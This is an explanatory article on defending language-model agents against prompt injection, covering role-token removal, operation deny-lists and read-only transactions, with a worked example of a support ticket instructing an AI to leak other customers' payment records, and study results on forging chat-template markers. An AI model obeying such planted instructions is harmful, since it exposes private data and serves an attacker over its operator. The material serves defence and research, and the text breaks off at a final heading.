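# Prompt injection defences: removing role tokens, deny-listing dangerous operations, and limiting model actions to read-only transactions

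## What is prompt injection, and where do these three defences act?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which text supplied as data makes the model follow instructions that its operator or user did not give. The data may be a web page, an email, a CV or a row in a database. The harm depends on what the software lets the model do. If the model only writes summaries, the attacker can make it write a false one. If it can query a database or send email, the attacker gets some use of the database or mailbox.

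Three defences are common where a model works with a database or a command line. Developers can strip role tokens, the markers that separate speakers in a conversation, from incoming text. They can check each operation the model proposes against a deny-list of forbidden operations. They can also run the model's queries inside a read-only transaction, a group of database statements during which the database refuses most changes to stored data.

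The term "prompt injection" comes from a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could be given a sentence to translate and instead obey it when it said to ignore the task and write something else. The model did this even when Goodside put a warning before the text that it might contain trick instructions. Willison worried about products that developers built by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, because any user could then override the developer's instructions. Three days after the post, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot built this way, and strangers soon got it to recite its instructions and make threats.

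Those attackers typed in the instructions themselves, which is direct prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in content that a model will later read on someone else's behalf. They showed that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the victim.

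### How a model reads a conversation

A language model reads tokens, numbered units that each stand for a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Software called a tokenizer turns text into tokens. A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's requests, its own replies and the results of its searches and queries as a single stream (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*).

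A chat template is a fixed format for joining messages. At each join, it inserts role markers, which are strings that show where a message begins or ends and who sent it. The usual roles are system (the operator's standing instructions), user, assistant (the model) and tool (results from outside the model).

Modern templates mark roles with single reserved tokens that only the template is supposed to insert, because anyone who could add text to the conversation could forge a marker made of ordinary text. When the same characters appear in an email, the tokenizer should encode them as several ordinary tokens. The token stream therefore contains a reliable record of who sent what. Edelman and colleagues point out that a two-layer transformer could recover this record by finding the latest reserved token and reading the role name that follows it. But training does not guarantee that a model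 will use this method, and current models often also rely on style and layout, an error that researchers call role confusion.

A model produces only tokens, so it relies on other software to act. It writes a tool call, a structured request such as a query or a shell command, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the token stream. An agent is a model that works through a task by making tool calls and reading their results. Many agents get their tools from an MCP server, a program that offers tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, provides an MCP server that lets an assistant manage tables and query data. The protocol standardises the connection but does not make the returned text trustworthy. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* describes the weakness as "a property of how LLMs interact with tools",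 which is correct, though it also favours the company.

### A support ticket, from storage to query

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant. Customers file tickets through a web form, which stores each ticket as a row in a database. The same database holds private records, including other customers' payment details, and the assistant can access all of it through an MCP server. One customer files a ticket about a late delivery and adds a few lines telling any AI system that reads it to look up the private records and post them as a reply in the ticket, where the customer can see them. Willison (2025) described a similar demonstration against Supabase's MCP server. The ticket then goes through the following steps.

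1. The web form saves the ticket. In storage it is a string of characters and does nothing.
2. A support worker asks the assistant to summarise the morning's tickets.
3. The model writes a tool call containing a query for open tickets, and the MCP server runs it.
4. The rows come back, and the chat template wraps them as a tool message. **Removing role markers** acts here, on the text going in. A filter deletes or alters anything in the ticket that looks like a role marker, so that the customer's lines cannot appear to close the tool message and open a new one from the support worker.
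5. The model decides on its next step. If the injection has worked, it proposes a query for the private records and then a statement that inserts them into the ticket. **The deny-list** acts here, on the operation proposed. A program checks each tool call against the list before passing it on.
6. The MCP server sends the statements to the database. **The read-only transaction** acts here, on the execution. The database refuses the insertion, whatever led the model to attempt it, but it still answers the query for the private records, because that query only reads.

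The customer never logs in to the database. Every query runs under the assistant's own database role, the account the MCP server uses to connect, and that account is allowed to read the tables in question.

The ticket table is also an unusually bad place for an agent to read from, because outsiders write the tickets. By contrast, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk of injection as low in a case study of a furniture shop's chatbot that looks up answers in internal documents, since employees wrote the documents and the company could trace a culprit. For an agent that writes SQL, the standard language for database queries, the same paper advises treating the database as an insecure source, especially if other people can modify its contents. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025)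 describes a similar case in which a merchant's description of a tea contains a hidden instruction to delete the table of users, and an agent asked to summarise products reads it.

### Ranking the senders

Recent models have usually had some training against prompt injection before a developer adds any of the three defences. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were vulnerable because they gave a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's. They proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results.

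They trained the model on two kinds of data. For instructions that agreed with higher-ranked ones, they split a compound request, such as "write a twenty-line poem in Spanish", into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. The training has to teach both behaviours, because a model that ignored everything below the system message would be safe from injection but useless. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to system message extraction improved by 63%, though it also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

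OpenAI has since added a developer level between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule formally. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses. Take the roles in descending order, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions allow. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

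In words, each role may narrow the choice further, and an instruction that would leave no acceptable response drops out.

The rule is weaker than it looks when applied to the ticket. The support worker asked for a summary, the injected instruction adds a query and a reply, and the model can do all three in one response. Under a literal reading of the rule, the model should ignore the injected instruction only if the operator or the support worker has said something that rules it out, such as an order to leave the private records alone. Wallace and colleagues avoided this gap by assuming, in their training data, that any instruction that appeared during browsing or tool use should be ignored. That is a sensible default for tickets, but it does not suit every job, because people sometimes want an agent to follow the instructions in a document.

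Training of this kind makes models more resistant to prompt injection, but some attacks still succeed. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions, which an attacking model kept rewriting as the defender improved. When people then attacked the trained model, adapting their attempts as they went, it followed the higher-ranked instruction in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8%. It still failed in nearly one case in eight, and a customer whose first attack fails can try again in another ticket. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

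### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a user's input into a command. A quotation mark in the input can end the data early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The program writes the command with a placeholder and supplies the input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command, whatever characters it contains. This works because a parser with exact rules reads every query. Summers and colleagues point out that a purely syntactic fix is enough for SQL, while a language model has no clear separation of code from data for such a fix to restore.

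In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar, a way to call a model with the instruction in one field and the data in another. A reader told him that one of OpenAI's models already accepted separate instruction and input fields, but injection through the input field still worked. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), published four days after his first post, he admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought the two-field design would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build with the model architecture of the time.

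Parameterised queries would not stop the support ticket attack. Even if the web form uses them flawlessly, the ticket's text is stored in the table unchanged, as it should be. The model later writes a query for the private records, and that query is valid SQL from an account with permission to run it. The database parses both queries correctly, but between them the model treats the customer's text as an instruction.

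In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He had noticed that security professionals with a background in web applications tended to assume the two problems were alike, and he thinks this is dangerous because it leads them to expect a complete fix. In a database, instructions are things the engine does and data is what it stores or uses in a query, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model predicts a continuation from all the text so far, so "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data for it, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

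This description of the input is a little too strong. Reserved tokens do mark the boundary between a ticket and a request, and an outsider should not be able to forge them, but nothing forces the model to respect that boundary. A SQL parser cannot treat a parameter as a command, whereas a model has learned from examples how much weight to give the boundary and can give it too little. Even if the model knew exactly who sent each piece of text, it would still have to judge which lower-ranked instructions it may follow. The practical conclusion therefore still holds, at least for current models.

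David C suggests that developers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that anyone can fix a language model in the same way. He therefore tells developers to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an injection. He adds that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

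Removing role markers is meant to make prompt injection less likely to succeed, by taking away one way of passing off a customer's text as the support worker's. Deny-lists and read-only transactions limit the damage once the model has been misled, but do not stop it being misled. David C puts more faith in safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues go further. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

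David C also warns against deny-lists, specifically lists of suspicious phrases in the input, which an attacker can reword endlessly. A deny-list of operations checks commands instead. Commands should be easier to list because they follow a grammar, though the same command can also be written in more than one way.

### Measuring a defence

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model follows the injected instructions, and this rate depends heavily on the test conditions. The trade publication VentureBeat compared results that Anthropic released in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within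 200 attempts was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one success in 200 would be almost certain, so some test scenarios were probably much harder to break than others.

A model may reject an injected request because it would reject that request from anyone, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model mistook the sender. Edelman and colleagues therefore measure how often the model complies when the real user makes the same request, and divide the compliance rate for injected requests by this baseline.

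The largest distortion comes from testing with old attacks. An adaptive attack is designed or searched for with knowledge of the defence, typically by trying a wording, scoring the model's response and revising. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences this way. Most had originally been published with attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Three of the defences worked by changing the prompt. Two of those were meant to keep the model on the user's task, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an automated search raised the rate above 95% for both. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers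 generous computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A shop might reasonably care how much it takes, but a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop a customer who can keep rewriting the ticket.

Attack success rate also measures some defences better than others. If the misled assistant tries to post the private records and the database blocks the attempt, a strict count still records a successful attack because the model followed the ticket's instructions, even though nothing reached the customer. For a deny-list or a read-only transaction, it is more useful to count the harmful operations that were carried out.

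## How are role markers removed from untrusted text, and which ones survive?

A customer who types a closing role marker into a support ticket is trying to end the tool message early and make the next lines look like a message from the support worker. If the tokenizer converts the typed marker to the same reserved token that the chat template inserts, the forged marker is identical to a real one.

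To prevent this, developers can delete marker strings from the ticket, escape them by replacing some of their characters, or have the tokenizer encode them as ordinary text. Deletion and escaping change the ticket's text before the tokenizer reads it, while encoding the markers as ordinary text leaves every character in place and changes only the token IDs.

### One marker, two encodings

Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, has a marker that opens an assistant message. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, encoded this marker twice with the model's own tokenizer. With the default settings, it became the single reserved token 32001. With one option switched on, it became six tokens (529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958), which are ordinary pieces of text that could appear in any document.

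Both versions decode to the same string. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel example from Qwen3, a family of models whose parameters anyone can download. A twelve-character marker there becomes either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. An attacker controls the characters, but the server's operator decides which version the model receives, because the tokenizer runs on the server. The request and the audit log look the same either way.

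Operators often leave the serving software's defaults in place, and these determine whether marker strings in untrusted text become reserved tokens. When Zhan and colleagues tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, it turned marker strings inside tool results into reserved tokens. A company that uses a model through a hosted service can't control this and depends on its provider, though some providers reject input that contains these strings.

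OpenAI's 2023 notes on ChatML, the chat format of its ChatGPT models, describe two ways to write down a conversation (copied in edwardzjl, 2023, *openai's chat markup language*). One stores each marker as an object separate from the text. The other combines markers and text in a single string, which OpenAI labelled unsafe because a user could type a marker, with results "similar to SQL injections". Microsoft's guide for Azure customers, *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, recommends stopping users from entering marker strings, but its sample code inserts the user's message between the markers without checking for them.

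Willison's post relayed an August 2024 warning from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy objected to tokenizers that convert marker strings into reserved tokens wherever they occur in the input, and he too compared the flaw to SQL injection. Willison expected the standard function for filling in a chat template to handle the problem correctly, but wanted confirmation. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) later tested 256 chat tokenizers from the most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. With default settings, all 256 converted a marker string in a user's message into a reserved token, and 99.6% also did so through the template function.

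Mistral AI tried to prevent role-marker injection by redesigning its tokenizer. The company explains in *Control Tokens* that its first tokenizer encoded role markers as ordinary text, which any user could type. Later versions insert reserved tokens directly by number, and Mistral AI argues that users can never inject them because they have no string form. This is true only if all the software around the model follows the same rule. Yang and colleagues ran the marker strings of Ministral 3, a Mistral model, through its standard tokenizer and got reserved tokens.

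### Deleting the strings

A deletion filter searches the ticket for each marker string on a list and removes it. One pass can fail because deleting a string joins the text on either side of it, and the joined text can spell a marker. If the filter works through the list in order, deleting a later entry can also complete a marker it has already searched for.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) fixed both faults by repeating the filter. StruQ separates a developer's prompt from untrusted data with five reserved tokens, and uses a model trained to ignore instructions in the data. The filter deletes the strings for those five tokens, plus a doubled hash sign, one after another, and runs again if the text has changed. Every pass that changes the text shortens it, so the loop must end, and it ends only when a complete pass finds none of the six strings left.

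The filter list includes the doubled hash sign, although it is not a reserved token. StruQ's format is based on an older one that introduced each section with hash signs, and Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could still imitate those headings with some success. Removing doubled hashes also damages any document that uses them for headings, as many Markdown files do.

A filter protects against only the strings on its list, and the right list depends on the model. The chat templates of the five models that Yang and colleagues tested had between four reserved tokens (Llama 3.1) and thirteen (Gemma 4), and each model family spells its markers differently. A developer who switches models but keeps the old filter may have no protection.

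Deleting role markers stops reserved tokens from getting through if the filter lists every marker. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variants of marker strings by changing case, spacing and Unicode form. Without a defence, 27.3% of the variants put a reserved token into the model's input, but none did when the filters listed every marker. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Separator Injection Attack* that filtering reduced their attack's effectiveness to that of simpler attacks, but that a slightly altered spelling passes the filter. Such a spelling normally doesn't produce the reserved token, although a model may still treat it as a boundary.

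### Escaping the characters

Escaping replaces a character that has a special meaning with a code that stands for it. Web developers escape angle brackets in users' comments so that a browser displays them instead of reading them as HTML. Many developers build prompts with tools designed for web pages, so they get HTML escaping without choosing it as a defence against prompt injection.

In Handlebars, one of these tools, a developer writes a template with slots for data. A slot in double braces escapes its data, while a slot in triple braces inserts it unchanged. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, asked which role markers the double-brace slot breaks. The escaping function rewrites ampersands, angle brackets, quotation marks, apostrophes and equals signs, but leaves square brackets, colons and hash signs unchanged. Rashidi could therefore answer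 this by running the marker strings through the function, without using a model.

The table gives the results and then attack success rates for GPT-4o mini when the injected text contained an instruction to abandon the task and print a code.

| Marker family | Characters it relies on | Marker strings that survive escaping | Attack success, unescaped | Attack success, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
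| ChatML | Angle brackets | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | Angle brackets | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | Angle brackets | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |
| Llama 2 | Angle and square brackets | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| "Human" and "Assistant" labels | Colons | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Markdown headings | Hash signs | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
| No markers | None | Not applicable | 88% | 90% |

These rates come from a larger experiment in which Rashidi wrote 16 scenarios, such as summarising a document or sorting email, and planted a secret in each prompt. The injected text asked the model either to print the code or to reveal the secret. Rashidi ran every combination of scenario, goal, marker family and slot type three times on four models. Including controls with no injection, this made 5,760 trials.

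Escaping had the clearest effect on GPT-4o mini, where it lowered the code-printing attack's overall success rate from 68% to 54%. The large drops came in families where escaping breaks the markers at least in part. The rate fell from 97% to 91% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 96% to 94% for GPT-4.1 mini, though the latter drop could be chance. Both models obeyed a plain instruction with no markers almost every time, so breaking the markers could do little to protect them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 0% with or without escaping. None of the four models showed a statistically clear difference when the attack targeted the secret.

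The analysis of the strings applies to any model, but the success rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, GPT-4o mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1 mini from April 2025, and no attacks succeeded against the newest of the four models even without escaping. Each figure in the table also comes from only 16 scenarios.

Another limitation is that Rashidi sent each prompt to a hosted service as a single user message, so even intact markers reached the model as ordinary text. Rashidi expects escaping to matter more on a server that converts marker strings into reserved tokens. This seems right for ChatML and Llama 3, where escaping would prevent the conversion. Colon labels and Markdown headings are usually plain text, with no reserved token to forge. Mistral's markers do have reserved tokens, but their string forms use square brackets, which HTML escaping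 would leave intact for the tokenizer to convert.

The protection also depends on when the software reverses the escaping. Microsoft (2024) explains that Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building applications on language models, escapes inserted content by default and decodes it after splitting the prompt into separate messages. The escaping therefore stops a ticket from creating its own message during the split, but any role markers in the ticket then reach the model's server in their original form. Rashidi's prompts were still escaped when they reached the model, so the protection measured there may not carry over to Semantic Kernel, even though Rashidi names it as a typical user of Handlebars templates.

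### Encoding markers as ordinary text

A typical tokenizer first searches the text for entries in a table of added tokens and replaces each one with its number. It then splits the remaining text into ordinary pieces. A role marker in a ticket becomes a reserved token during the table search, so a defence should prevent the conversion at that stage.

Hugging Face, which runs the largest public library of open-weight models, added an option for this to its tokenizer software in August 2023. The option, split_special_tokens, is the one Willison switched on for Phi-3. It is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation.

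Switching the option on is often not enough, because it affects only tokens declared special in the table. Many model developers declare the markers for system, user and assistant messages as special but not the markers for tool calls and tool results, so the tokenizer still converts those. Hugging Face's function for adding tokens declares them non-special by default. According to the documentation, this declaration "mostly changes the normalization behavior", meaning the way the software tidies text before matching it. A developer adding a tool marker could easily miss that the declaration also affects security.

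Zhan and colleagues measured how common this is among the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. For each model, they encoded every added token with the option off and then on. If the result was the same single number both times, the option had no effect on that token. They counted a token only if an attacker could produce it by typing its string into a message.

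Many models share a tokenizer, so the 400 models had only 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option left at least one tool-protocol token intact. These 33 configurations had between 1 and 19 such tokens, with a median of 4. Qwen3 had six and DeepSeek-V3.1 had thirteen, while Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models had none. Zhan and colleagues count the markers around a model's reasoning as tool-protocol tokens, so some of the 33 configurations may not expose tool results. Yang and colleagues counted only tokens that the chat template inserts and reached a similar figure. With the option on, they could still forge a token in 56.6% of their 256 tokenizers, including 84.7% of those in the Qwen family and none from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

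The gap is a problem for the support assistant because a ticket reaches the model inside a tool result. With a model like Qwen3 and the option on, the customer could no longer forge the start of a system message, but could still close the tool result and open a false one, which might appear to contain data from a more trustworthy source.

To fix this, Zhan and colleagues propose a source-aware encoder. The server encodes the trusted parts of the prompt as usual and encodes the ticket using a copy of the tokenizer with only the table search removed. It then joins the two lists of numbers. The server must not join the text before tokenizing it, because the ordinary tokenizer would turn the ticket's markers into reserved tokens.

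They warn against two simpler repairs that fail without an error message. One is to rely on the existing option, which skips non-special tokens. The other is to send the ticket straight to the component that splits text into pieces, bypassing both the table and the steps that prepare the text. The software then drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for emoji. A developer who tests this second repair only on marker strings won't notice these errors.

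Removing the table search is enough when the reserved tokens exist only in the table. In Moonshot's Kimi K2, five tool markers have numbers inside the ordinary vocabulary, so the splitting stage can produce them without the table search. For such models, Zhan and colleagues exclude those numbers and choose the shortest remaining way to split the text. A valid split always exists because the vocabulary includes each individual byte.

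Yang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same design. They state the goal as a condition on the encoder E that handles message content. If C is the set of reserved tokens that the template uses, then

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t.

No written text can produce a reserved token. The software fills the template with placeholders, writes the template's reserved tokens directly as numbers, and sends everything else through an encoder whose table of reserved tokens is empty. Zhan and colleagues' version requires the operator to label the untrusted parts of the prompt. Yang and colleagues' version needs no labels because it treats the content of every message alike.

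Both designs offer a stronger guarantee than a filter because nobody has to maintain a list of strings. Zhan and colleagues found that encoding the role markers as ordinary text cut attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families. But both designs require control of the tokenizer, so a developer who rents a model has to rely on the provider or fall back on deletion and escaping.

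### Damage to legitimate text

Some people have good reasons to write role markers. A customer might report that a shop's chatbot printed a strange string in angle brackets, and quote it in the ticket. A filter that deletes role markers would remove the string, so the assistant would summarise the complaint without it. Nobody could recover the string from the filtered text, because tickets with and without the marker can come out identical.

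Rejecting the text outright causes a similar problem. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, krzysztop described a project for learning about language models. Its files contained a ChatML marker, so the coding assistant would not accept them as context. krzysztop was told that this was a deliberate guardrail against prompt injection that users could not turn off.

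Yang and colleagues measured the damage with 200 questions about blocks of text that contained a model's own markers. The model had to copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace each one with a given word. Average accuracy across five models was 8.5% with no defence, partly because a model that tries to copy a marker can emit the reserved token that ends its own message. Deleting the markers reduced accuracy to 2.2%. Escaping them by substituting similar-looking wide characters raised it to 24.1%, and encoding them as ordinary text raised it to 59.9%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks without markers stayed at about 89% under every method. The blocks were artificial, so the test doesn't show how often a real support desk would receive such text.

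Changes to harmless text are probably rare. Zhan and colleagues ran their encoder on 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo with the injections removed, and it changed no tokens. AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates agents doing office and banking work. They also had an agent attempt 57 of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, and it completed 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without. That difference is well within chance, but the test was too small to reliably detect a loss much smaller than 14 percentage points.

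## How much protection does removing the real role tokens give?

An injected instruction succeeds much more often when it imitates the model's chat template. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared injected instructions wrapped in role markers with the same instructions in plain text. Across six open-weight models, the average attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 5.18% to 32.05% with the markers. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that gives an agent one poisoned tool result and checks which tool it calls next, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%. The effect varied a lot between models. On AgentDojo, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from 0.3% to 51.4%, while Grok-2, whose template separates speakers only lightly, went from 6.1% to 19.3%.

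These figures don't show how much of the attack a developer can stop at the tokenizer. With default settings, the tokenizer turns a forged marker into a reserved token. Encoding the marker as ordinary text instead should stop most of the attack if models respond mainly to the reserved token, but it will do little if they respond mainly to the marker's spelling. Chang and colleagues cut the attack's success on a Qwen3 model from 54.8% to 17.5% by writing the template in look-alike characters, but this changed both the spelling and the tokens.

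### Holding the text fixed

In September 2026, Zhan and colleagues separated the two by keeping every character of the prompt the same and changing only the encoding. Each of their InjecAgent cases had a user's task, a set of tools and a poisoned tool result. The poisoned text appeared to end the tool message and open a system message containing the attacker's instruction. An attack succeeded if the model's next response called the tool the attacker wanted.

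They ran each case in three versions with identical text:

- Reserved: the forged markers become reserved tokens.
- Split: the tokenizer encodes the forged markers as ordinary text.
- Matched: the forged markers stay reserved, but some ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are in smaller pieces than usual.

The matched version is there because splitting the markers also lengthens the prompt, by 7 to 33 tokens depending on the model, and an unfamiliar token sequence can change a model's behaviour on its own. In each case, Zhan and colleagues broke up just enough ordinary text to give the matched prompt exactly as many tokens as the split one. They then defined the gap as

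Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split),

where ASR is the attack success rate. The two prompts have the same characters and the same length in tokens, so the gap measures what the reserved tokens are worth to the attacker. It is probably a slight underestimate. The matched version cuts words in places where a tokenizer never would, and any confusion this causes lowers the matched rate.

The benchmark has two types of attack: direct harm, where the attacker wants a harmful action, and data stealing. Zhan and colleagues sampled 400 cases of each type for each model and ran every case in every version, so they could compare versions on the same cases. They repeated each experiment three to five times. Even with random sampling turned off, some outcomes changed between runs because of how the server grouped its calculations, so they accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run.

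### What the reserved tokens are worth

The table shows attack success rates for direct harm. The "plain words" column gives the rate for the same injection with no template markers. The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates, so they can differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rates shown.

| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain words | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
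| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 | 2.2 to 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 | 53.0 to 63.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 | 54.8 to 65.2 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 | 53.0 to 64.0 |

On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded in 98.2% of the 400 cases (about 393) with reserved tokens, and in 39.7% (about 159) with the same text encoded as ordinary tokens. Using ordinary tokens stopped about 234 attacks. The extra tokens explain almost none of this reduction, since the attack still succeeded about 391 times in the version matched for those extra tokens.

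However, an attacker who expects the repair has no reason to send the markers. Plain words succeeded on Llama-3.1 in about 206 cases, more than the split markers did, so a fairer estimate is that the repair reduces successes from 393 to about 206. The correction matters even more for data stealing on Seed-OSS-36B, where splitting the markers lowered success from 76.9% to 39.3% but plain words succeeded 57.8% of the time. An attacker who switched to plain words would lose only 19 percentage points. On GLM-4.5, the plain injection almost never worked, so the large reduction still holds.

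Qwen3-8B is the exception among the four. Splitting the markers lowered attack success by only 8 points for direct harm and made no measurable difference for data stealing. Attacks using plain words succeeded far less often than those using split markers, so this model was responding to the template's spelling. Zhan and colleagues checked this by capitalising the first letter of each split marker, which lowered success by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and changed it by less than 10 points on every other model they tested.

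Reserved tokens probably carry so much weight because of instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests in a conversation. During this stage the model meets role markers only at real message boundaries, so it can learn that the token means a new message has begun. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after tuning by measuring how strongly each leaned towards the attacker's tool over the user's. None of the untuned versions favoured the reserved marker, and all three models gave it more weight after tuning.

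The standard tokenizer option leaves tool markers intact on many models, so Zhan and colleagues also tested an attack that uses only those markers to forge a second tool result. On the four models that have such markers, using the real reserved tokens raised the attack's success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points. Even before the tokens were removed, this attack succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than a forged system message, so an operator who uses only the standard option is still protected against the more dangerous attack.

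### When the model cannot reason first

Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. In one experiment, Zhan and colleagues ran the direct-harm cases with and without this reasoning. When they suppressed it, attack success with reserved tokens barely changed, going from 84.3% to 86.8%. With split markers, attack success fell from 74.7% to 35.7%, and the gap widened from 8.8 points to 49.8. Much of the fall came from responses that called no tool, which rose from 25% to 64%.

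So the reserved token seems to make the model recognise a new message immediately, while Qwen3-8B seems to need its reasoning to reach the same conclusion from ordinary text. The larger Qwen3-32B showed a weaker version of this pattern, with a gap of 17.6 points when reasoning and 34.7 when not. This suggests that reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more suspicious of a forged message. The pattern did not hold for GLM-4.5, which had a large gap with its reasoning on, and suppressing the reasoning changed that gap by only 2 to 4 points.

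### Why an earlier experiment found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had already made nearly the same comparison on Qwen3-8B in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*. Breaking each role marker into single characters reduced the probability that the model would produce the attacker's tool call from 100.00% to 99.99%, but removing the brackets from the markers reduced it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like tags and does not need the special tokens.

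The earlier study's measure was already close to its ceiling. It used cases where the template attack worked and a plain injection failed, and in those cases the probability was so high that a weaker attack would barely lower it. Zhan and colleagues took the same kind of measurement on their own cases, supplying the opening of a tool call and recording how likely the model was to name the attacker's tool. On Qwen3-8B, the character-by-character split lowered this probability only from 99.998% to 99.860%, which reproduces the earlier result. But when the model responded freely, the same split lowered the attack success rate by 54 percentage points. On Llama-3.1, where fewer cases were at the ceiling, the probability itself fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

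If a measurement starts the tool call for the model, it also can't show that an attack would have failed because the model wouldn't have started one itself. Deng and colleagues were right that spelling matters a great deal to Qwen3-8B, but their result doesn't support the wider claim that reserved tokens are unimportant.

### Smaller gaps in complete tasks

InjecAgent stops at the model's next tool call. AgentDojo runs the whole task and counts an attack only if the attacker's goal has actually come about by the end. Zhan and colleagues fixed a set of 409 pairs of user task and injected task in advance, and found gaps of 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. A second set of 224 pairs added the other two models that they could compare there:

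| Model and type of task | Reserved | Matched | Split | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 21.0% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, travel | 26.3% | 30.2% | 4.7% | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, banking | 22.5% | 19.1% | 6.7% | 12.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, banking | 28.1% | 22.1% | 7.5% | 14.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, travel | 2.4% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 3.5 |

The table shows five of the ten combinations of model and task type. The gap was positive in all ten, and in six of them it was significant in every run.

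These gaps look modest mainly because the attack succeeds less often to begin with. An agent has to complete the whole injected task, and small models often fail at that for reasons unrelated to security. The repair removed about 70% of the successful attacks on Llama-3.1's banking tasks, compared with about 60% on InjecAgent. The benefit can be uneven, though, and on Qwen3-8B's banking tasks most of the previously successful attacks still worked.

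### Attackers who adapt

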